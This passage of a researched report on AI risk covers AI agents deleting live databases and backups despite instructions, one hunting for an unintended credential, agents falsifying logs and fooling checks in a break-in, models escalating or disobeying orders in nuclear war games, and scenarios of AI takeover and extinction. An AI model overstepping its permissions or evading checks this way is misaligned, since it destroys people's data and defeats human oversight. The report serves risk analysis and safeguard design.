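As in the city archive example, whether the loss was permanent depended on which copies the agent could delete. Worryingly, none of the three owners could count on the copy that saved their data. Lemkin's agent had said no copy existed, Grigorev couldn't see one, and Crane believed three months of data was lost.

Written rules did not stop the agents. Lemkin's warnings had no effect, and PocketOS's agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. After the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but an explanation that a model writes afterwards may not describe what actually led to its actions.

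Human supervision also failed. Grigorev had earlier rejected the agent's good advice to keep the two websites' systems separate, because combining them would save $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev was following the agent's work when it said that destroying the systems through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and let it go ahead because this sounded logical. Human approval adds little protection when the person doesn't understand what a command will delete.

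Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the credential. Crane says that Railway gave every credential the same broad powers. Railway says that more limited credentials were available, but admits that its website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a credential gave it too much access. On either account, PocketOS had given its agent far more access than the company knew.

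Delays and separate copies protect data more reliably than instructions to the agent. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, and it now applies the same delay to commands sent directly by other software. This gives someone two days to undo a deletion that previously took nine seconds, as long as the agent can't cancel the delay. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, restores one every night to check that it works, and runs all the commands himself.

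### Later reports and a false alarm

Similar reports continued through 2026, though the evidence is thinner. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal website's live database within ten minutes, after treating it as a disposable copy. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, backups and other sources saved most of the hobby project's data but apparently not all of it.

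In September another Reddit user claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, TechRadar reported in *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The user has since deleted the post. In November Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a job that involved renumbering pages. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept old versions that Claude couldn't reach, according to Cross (2026) in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

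At least one widely shared story of an AI deleting data was wrong. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted an entire series of a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and said that human error and a failed backup were to blame and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again, but viewers will have to wait until 2027.

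We can't estimate from these reports how often agents permanently destroy data. Dramatic accidents attract millions of readers, which makes them look common, while a company that permanently loses its customers' records has a strong reason not to disclose it.

### How fast automated systems have done damage

The three older failures in this table show what can happen when faulty or malicious software reaches thousands of machines or a stock exchange. None involved modern AI.

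| Event | Duration | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012: faulty software placed millions of unintended trades | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Investors rescued the firm within a week, and it merged with a rival in 2013 |
| NotPetya, June 2017: Russian malware spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide | Hours | Over $10 billion, by a US government estimate | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days |
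| CrowdStrike, July 2024: a faulty security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes until the company withdrew it | $5.4 billion for large US companies, by an insurance analyst's estimate | About 97% of the machines were running again within a week |

Knight's loss per minute is easy to calculate:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight servers, so that server started running an old program instead. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made it worse. The exchange cancelled trades in only a few stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss.

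NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom could not restore the files. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It also lost almost every copy of the directory that controlled who could use its network. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Without that copy, the recovery would have been much slower.

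The CrowdStrike update affected an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those that had already crashed, many of which needed manual repair.

None of these programs was intelligent. Knight's could trade with the firm's money, CrowdStrike's ran with high privileges on millions of computers, and NotPetya could copy itself. An AI agent that managed updates for a large software company could have CrowdStrike's reach without being especially capable.

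### When an outage does lasting harm

A computer outage at a hospital can cause permanent harm even if the systems are later restored, because patients may die during the outage. In June 2024 criminals launched a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

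Losing the only copy of something can also turn a temporary failure into a permanent one. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed a storage service holding 858 terabytes of officials' work. The government had no backup, reportedly because there was too much data. An AI agent with permission to delete that service could have caused the same loss.

Other failures last because services depend on each other. During a severe freeze in February 2021, Texas grid operators cut power to millions of homes to keep the whole grid from collapsing. They also cut power to some gas facilities that supplied power stations, which reduced the electricity supply further. The grid's manager said the grid had come within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of a collapse that might have lasted weeks. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from the cold.

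### How a power grid fails and recovers

A power grid must keep supply and demand balanced from second to second. When a line or power station fails, the rest of the grid has to make up for it. If this overloads another line, protective devices disconnect it before it is damaged, which increases the load on the remaining lines. The failure can then spread faster than any operator can react.

In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, and for over an hour the operators didn't realise they were missing warnings. Several power lines sagged into trees and shut down. The failure eventually cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and a joint task force of the two governments found that some parts of the US waited four days to get it back. A later study estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

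The collapse in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, was even faster. Voltage rose out of control, power stations disconnected automatically, and almost the whole peninsula lost power in under half a minute. Engineers had the transmission network running again about 16 hours later. They could restore it that quickly because protective devices had cut off the electricity before it could damage the equipment.

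A much longer blackout would probably require damage to equipment that is hard to replace, such as the large transformers that raise or lower the voltage of a whole region's supply. A US government advisory council reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks (about one and a half to four years) for new ones. Utilities keep some spares and can often route power around a broken transformer, but they could not replace or bypass dozens at once.

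Software can cause physical damage. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator in a test by sending commands to its controls. But to keep a whole region without power for years, an attacker would have to get past separate protections at many sites before anyone cut off their access. That is far harder than deleting a database, and an agent is very unlikely to do it by accident.

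### How much infrastructure does AI control?

Most of the AI in power grids forecasts demand and weather or looks for signs that equipment is about to fail. People and conventional software still operate the switches. Control rooms have begun to use language models, mainly for paperwork. California's grid operator, for example, announced a trial in 2025 of software that reads and analyses reports of planned outages.

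In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to check whether a task needs AI, keep people responsible for decisions, and plan for going back to conventional controls. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. Where possible, they recommend sending data out to an AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the operational technology.

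This advice is sensible but not binding. Keeping the AI outside the control network also doesn't protect against operators who follow its recommendations without checking them, as the officials did in the earlier finance ministry example.

### What limits the damage

Manual operation is a safeguard because workers can sometimes restore a service without its computers. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations and worked the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment could still run without the computers and the companies had people who knew how to use it. A highly automated grid with fewer staff might recover more slowly.

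Separate networks, like those Khlaaf describes in nuclear plants, help only if they are actually separate. A maintenance laptop that connects to both networks or a credential stored in the wrong file can undo that separation.

Staged updates limit how far a fault can spread before someone notices it. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and stopped there, only 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases such updates in stages. Staging delays urgent security fixes, which tempts companies to skip it.

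US stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. These halts give people time to think during a general panic, but they would not have saved Knight, because its losses came from its own trades while the wider market kept working. A limit on the firm's own orders would have helped far more. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls of this kind.

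### Wide access, modest skill

The deletions support the access view. The agents had no money or authority of their own and needed only the ordinary ability to run commands. Buying a better model would not have been an obvious solution either, since Crane stresses that PocketOS was already paying for what he considered the best one available.

Skill still played some part at PocketOS, where the agent searched for a credential that nobody had meant it to use. A less resourceful agent might have stopped at the first error and asked for help. As agents get better at working around obstacles, forgotten passwords and credentials with too much access will become more dangerous, even if companies don't deliberately grant any new access.

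Access alone would probably not be enough for an AI system to cause a long blackout. It would also need the skill to defeat many separate protections at once, unless grid operators had already connected those protections to the same system.

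## Can an AI kill on a global scale?

The blackouts and outages described above killed hundreds of people at most. Killing millions or billions would probably take nuclear weapons, a disease that spreads from person to person, or damage to the global climate. Today's AI systems don't appear able to use any of these without human help. But the companies that build them already worry about how much biological knowledge they can provide, and the best-known study of the question didn't rule out human extinction.

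### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out, and tried to prove it wrong. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

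They examined whether an AI system could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation, and they set aside whether a system would want to kill everyone. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis that an AI system couldn't do it, but failing to find one among three candidates can't prove that hypothesis.

**Nuclear war** was the least likely of the three to cause extinction, according to RAND. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. If an AI system somehow launched them all, there would be one for every 12,000 square kilometres of land, an area slightly smaller than Connecticut. RAND found that the warheads could not irradiate all the world's usable farmland and that the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, so some people would survive.

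**Disease** was harder to dismiss. Suppose an illness killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 alive, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity. RAND thought that somebody probably could design diseases that killed nearly everyone they infected, but communities would cut themselves off as soon as they saw what was happening. This matters more than the last fraction of a percent of lethality:

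Survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

If 1% of people avoid infection, the same 99.99% lethal disease leaves about 83 million survivors, a hundred times as many as if everyone were infected. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore have to hunt down isolated groups after the pandemic. RAND could not decide whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

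**Deliberate warming** came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Industry can make greenhouse gases that last for centuries and are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and RAND calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere habitable. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. RAND calls the more powerful gases "a true extinction threat", as quoted by The Sociable, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

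The operation would be very hard to hide. Making 300 million tonnes over ten years means producing about 82,000 tonnes a day. In 2018, scientists reported in *Nature* that somebody was secretly emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas, which they had detected from monitoring stations thousands of kilometres away. An operation on RAND's scale would release more than twice that amount a year if it leaked 0.1% of its output. However, the scientists took several years to notice the banned gas.

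RAND also considered combinations of attacks. An AI system might not need a perfectly lethal disease if it could attack the survivors in another way. A small remaining population would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow long after the original attack.

### The four requirements

RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail without any one of them. They fit the three views of the danger unevenly:

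| Requirement | What it depends on | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | How developers train the system, or what somebody tells it to do | None of them |
| Control of key physical systems | Whether people connect the system to them, or whether it can break in | Access, or capability |
| Human help and concealment | Money, trust and authority, or skill at deceiving people | Power and capability |
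| The ability to carry on without people | How many robots and self-running factories and power stations exist | Mostly access |

Capability alone doesn't satisfy any of these conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a skilled enough system could obtain the second and third for itself, as Sable does in their story. The fourth is harder to obtain through skill, because a system can't rely on robots that don't exist, and for now people have to build them.

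All three views mostly leave the first requirement aside, but it matters a great deal. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but also thinks it plausible that someone could unintentionally create an AI system that meets all four requirements. These claims are compatible because the system would have to aim at extinction, but its developers need not have intended it to.

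The requirement of hostile intent is too strict, however. All three of RAND's scenarios needed it because they involved two weapons and a deliberate attack on the climate. A system with some other goal might take the land and energy that people need to live, even if neither it nor any human wanted people dead. Bales calls this possibility incapacitation.

Developers can't say with confidence that their models lack harmful goals. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents in hacking tests. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. It judges that safeguards would probably prevent irreversible catastrophes arising from Anthropic's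 own use of the models if the misalignment is known to the company or appears only in certain situations. It is less confident about a model with hidden bad goals that affected everything it did.

### An AI in control would have no need to hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objected that RAND had answered the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only have to make people stop resisting. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of 9 million surrendered:

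1,150 ÷ 9 million ≈ 0.013%

An AI system might therefore take control after killing relatively few people. It could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter on the post wrote that there would be "no hurry" because the system would have billions of years.

The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army before the bombing brought about the surrender. The Dutch government carried on the war from London, and Allied armies freed the country five years later. Still, the occupation supports the Observatory's darker point about control. After the surrender, the Germans murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, using the country's population records to find them. And if an AI system controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to free people from it.

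The reply changes the question from how fast an AI system could kill to whether people could ever regain control. If they couldn't, even a very low rate of harm would be enough, without any single massacre. A population of 8.2 billion that shrinks by 1% a year falls below 5,000 in about 1,400 years.

Several of RAND's requirements would also become easier to meet. A system in control wouldn't need to hide, and it could keep people working in power stations until it had robots to replace them. It might even adopt the objective of causing extinction only centuries later.

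But this scenario depends on the control being permanent. The system would have to survive equipment failures, rebellions and perhaps rival AI systems for hundreds of years. Human empires haven't managed this, although an AI system that can copy itself wouldn't age or need a successor. The Observatory offers little evidence on how long such control would last. It calls its scenarios speculative and says that disagreements about them depend on what each reader finds plausible.

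The Observatory also asks why a superintelligent system would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose, which is the chess argument again. A commenter gives the natural reply that even a rogue superintelligence has a limited set of tools, so the Observatory should name one that RAND missed. The commenter also defends RAND's narrow scope, arguing that a study of extinction was never meant to reassure readers about nuclear war.

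### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. The disease in RAND's calculation would kill more than 8 billion people and leave 820,000 alive. A disease that killed just 1% of humanity would kill 82 million, roughly as many as the Second World War. Both losses would be irreversible. Xia and colleagues estimated in a 2022 study in *Nature Food* that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people.

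Government planners therefore also consider catastrophes short of extinction. RAND (2024) assessed both global catastrophic and existential risks for the US Department of Homeland Security, covering AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

Forecasters also think that smaller catastrophes are much more likely than human extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used forecasts from a tournament to calculate the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would cause extinction. The forecasts of "superforecasters", who had excellent records on earlier questions, implied a chance of about 0.2%, while those of specialists implied 3.9%.

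These estimates are rough. The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about 20 and predate today's AI systems. An academic review, *Extinction of the human species*, warns of "deep uncertainty" across the field. But both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably not cause extinction, so a study that counts only extinctions misses most of the risk.

### What AI models know about biology

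Disease deserves the closest attention because AI models are already useful in biological research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It also describes a specialised model that designed a working virus from scratch, although that virus infects bacteria, not people.

Newer general-purpose models do better still. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release in June 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI for biological risks, examined it with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. It also excelled at longer tasks, such as reproducing published biology software. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face, so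 the same system has skills in both biology and hacking.

An AI model can do well on a test without being much help to someone making a weapon. Researchers measure how much a model helps with "uplift" studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Participants do harmless stand-in tasks, partly because a realistic study might break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Early studies found little or no benefit. A later one, using a model without the usual safeguards, found that it helped substantially. Many of the early studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested were soon out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that larger studies are needed.

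Anthropic distinguishes between two levels of danger. At the first, a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. At the second, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first level but not the second. Anthropic sets its own thresholds and evaluates its own models, and it had revised the threshold for new weapons the month before. It also has a commercial reason not to find that a model has reached the second level, because that finding might require costly restrictions. But a company that wanted to play down the danger would be unlikely to announce that its model had reached the first level.

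*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also cites an international expert consensus that better models are reducing the expertise people need to misuse biology. Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Most of this research measures the danger of people misusing AI models, as those scientists did, and we learn much less from it about what an AI system would do by itself.

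### Proteins designed by general-purpose models

Until recently, only specialised software could design new proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. In November 2026, the OpenAI models mentioned earlier did so by reasoning and writing code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Drug developers often want a small protein that sticks to a particular target, so OpenAI and its partner Onava tested whether the models could design such proteins.

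凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results:

| Laboratory test | Designs tested | Designs that bound to the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Redesigned binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first test is the hardest and most important because the model had to invent the shapes. It succeeded at least once for every target, with help from specialised models that turned its shapes into protein sequences and chose which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, but that figure comes from a different experiment, so the comparison is only rough. On a computer-scored test of a related skill, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7%,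 compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, though nobody has yet checked those designs in a laboratory.

Unlike an infectious disease, a protein that binds to a target can't reproduce or spread, and most of its uses are medical. But the result shows that general-purpose models are acquiring abilities that used to require separate tools and people who knew how to use them. That lowers one barrier to an AI system doing difficult biological work.

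### Laboratories, suppliers and people

An 11% success rate also shows why laboratories matter. In an invented example, a medical project needs five new proteins, each with an 11% chance of working. The chance that five untested designs all work is tiny:

0.11⁵ ≈ 1 in 62,000

With a laboratory, the researchers can keep testing until each design works, which would take about 45 tests on average. A model that can't run experiments will almost certainly fail, while one with a modest laboratory will probably succeed. Better models will need fewer tests, but even if each of five designs had a 70% chance of working, the chance that all five would work is only about 17%.

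Some experts quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think that obtaining equipment and regulated materials, and carrying out the laboratory procedures, would still stop most novices. An AI system would find this even harder because it can't do the physical work itself. Any supplier or technician might also ask what the work is for.

Automation could remove some of these witnesses. AI agents can already operate laboratory equipment, and some laboratories let customers send instructions to robots over the internet. But people would still stock and repair the machines, and an agent would need an account and a way to pay. A rogue agent on a rented server would struggle to get these. A drug company's research agent that went wrong might already have them from its employer, along with the trust that comes from a long record of normal orders.

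As a safeguard, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by checking what the customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before sending anything. Screening works the same way whether a person or a program places the order, and it happens before any harm, when a delay does little damage. But it protects the public only where suppliers do it, and an order from a trusted company may attract less suspicion than one from a stranger.

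Automated laboratories could apply the same idea by requiring a named person to take responsibility for each project and having staff review unusual requests. They should also keep records that agents can't edit, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify theirs.

Safeguards on the models themselves vary widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version has strong biology filters, while approved organisations can apply for the less restricted one. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, to eligible organisations, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. Filters also hinder honest scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August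 2026 because so many were mistaken. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology.

Specialised biology software has far less protection. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

### Could an AI do it unaided?

"Unaided" could mean that no person knowingly helps the AI system, or that no person is involved at all. The second isn't possible yet. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died, so even the computers would fail.

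The strongest argument that an AI system could kill millions without anyone knowingly helping it starts with how ordinary the help it needs might look. Technicians run experiments for customers they have never met, and suppliers ship goods to companies they know only from a website. An AI system with expert knowledge could divide a project among people who each saw only one harmless-looking piece. It could also run many copies of itself and try again after each failure, as long as nobody connected the failures. Hundreds of agents have already cooperated in this way against Hugging Face.

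Robots may also make physical tasks easier for an AI. According to a RAND paper on robotics, millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Such robots might eventually reach isolated communities or keep power stations running, two of the biggest obstacles in the extinction study.

An AI system's dependence on people wouldn't necessarily protect us either. It gives a system with the goal of surviving a good reason not to start a pandemic. But that reason wouldn't stop a system that lacked this goal or misjudged what it was doing, and the disease would keep spreading after the servers had shut down.

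The best case against an AI being able to kill on a global scale is that many different things would have to go right. The system would have to do original science that still defeats most experts, working through intermediaries and unable to see or touch the work. It would need months of good judgement, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. It would also face physical problems such as spoiled samples, missed deliveries and puzzled staff, which it couldn't fix by running more copies of itself. One suspicious supplier could end the project. If there were an outbreak, people would isolate themselves and develop treatments, with help from their own AI systems.

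For now, the official assessments support the sceptics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also concluded in September that "we're not there yet". Systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. However, the International AI Safety Report dates from February, before agents were known to have broken into another company.

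On current evidence, a person using AI to make a biological weapon is a more immediate danger than an AI system making one unaided. The person can already handle materials, pay for them and give a reason for being in a laboratory, and may need only the expertise that models are starting to provide. An AI system lacks that access. As its scientific skill improves, its main obstacle will increasingly be the people who run laboratories and fill orders, so the danger depends heavily on whether automation leaves them able to notice and refuse suspicious requests.

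## What happens when AI takes part in military decisions?

The missiles, bombers and drones needed for a war already exist, and trained people stand ready to use them, so military decisions could be the fastest way for an AI system's mistake to cause mass death. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A nuclear war would do irreversible harm even if RAND is right that it would probably not cause extinction.

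Leaders have even less time than the missile's flight if they want to launch their own missiles before the enemy's arrive:

Time to decide = flight time − time to detect and check the attack − time to carry out a launch order

Suppose a country needs 10 minutes to check the evidence of a missile attack and 8 minutes to launch a response. If the incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the leader has 12 minutes to decide, but if it takes 15, there is no time left. An AI system that checked the evidence in 5 minutes would give the leader 5 more minutes to think in the 30-minute case. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks, and extra thinking time could be one of those opportunities. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns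 that AI may also shorten the time available to respond. A country can avoid much of this time pressure by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on hidden submarines, because its leaders can then wait before responding.

### Firing, recommending and warning

AI can contribute to a strike in three ways, and they leave people with different decisions:

| What the AI system does | What people still decide | How a mistake could cause a strike |
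|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks targets | Where and when to switch it on | It attacks the wrong target before anyone can intervene |
| Recommends a response | Whether to accept the recommendation | An officer approves a bad option because there is little time to question it |
| Supplies warning data | Whether and how to respond | Leaders respond to an attack that isn't happening |

Automatic firing is the most obvious danger, but it isn't new. Since the 1980s, navies have used guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision for each shot. Faulty warning data is harder to guard against because people still appear to be making every decision. A president in full control of the weapons could still order a strike because of a computer's mistake.

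In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) explains that early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that the integration of AI into nuclear systems has begun without the safeguards needed to manage it. It calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for new ways they could fail.

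### From a false alarm to a strike

Imagine two nuclear-armed neighbours in a border crisis. The first country's warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack. An AI adviser receives the alarm as fact and recommends moving missile launchers out of their bases and striking the neighbour's radar. An officer has four minutes to decide, and approves. The neighbour's automated defences detect the launchers moving and the radar failing, and fire at the launchers. The first country's leaders now see real explosions, which seem to confirm the false alarm.

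In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

Even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is:

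(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%

If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same system is about 91% likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous during a crisis, when officers have good reason to believe it.

An AI adviser that starts from a false alarm can reason correctly and still recommend a disastrous action. Its recommendation may also be harder to doubt than a raw alarm, because it comes with a fluent explanation. Petrov could see that the alarm reported only five missiles, but an officer who reads only a summary might never learn the number.

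In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have corrected the classification.

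Automated systems can cause trouble together even when each follows its own rule. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a book about flies above $23 million. One program kept its price slightly below its rival's, while the other charged about 1.27 times its rival's price, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. The owners could lower the prices once somebody noticed, but military systems that respond to each other could do irreversible damage within the first few rounds.

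People can break this chain at any step. They could check a second kind of sensor, call the other government, or forbid automated defences from firing across the border. Each of these precautions takes time or gives up some military advantage, so people are most tempted to skip them during a crisis, when they matter most.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models in military simulations since at least 2024. In one early study, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that the models escalated suddenly and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12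 models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

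On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which made the action one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the result but was not told that it was accidental.

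At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The models differed more in how far they went after that:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
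| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through accidents |

In one of those accidents, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Such accidents become likely over a long crisis. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of causing an accident, ten such actions have a 65% chance of causing at least one.

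Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

Threats rarely made the other side back down. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices.

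The game's rules help explain this. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, so a concession usually meant losing territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Real leaders can find deals that suit both sides, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

### Would models act this way outside a game?

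A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

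The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games contained an average of about 31 decisions:

329 turns × 2 sides ÷ 21 games ≈ 31

If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

So a model that almost never chooses to use nuclear weapons when asked once could still do so in about half of long crises. Payne's figure is still twice as high, and the rewards for escalation are a likely reason.

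Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be completely different. Human experts might be inconsistent too, but the study had no human comparison group.

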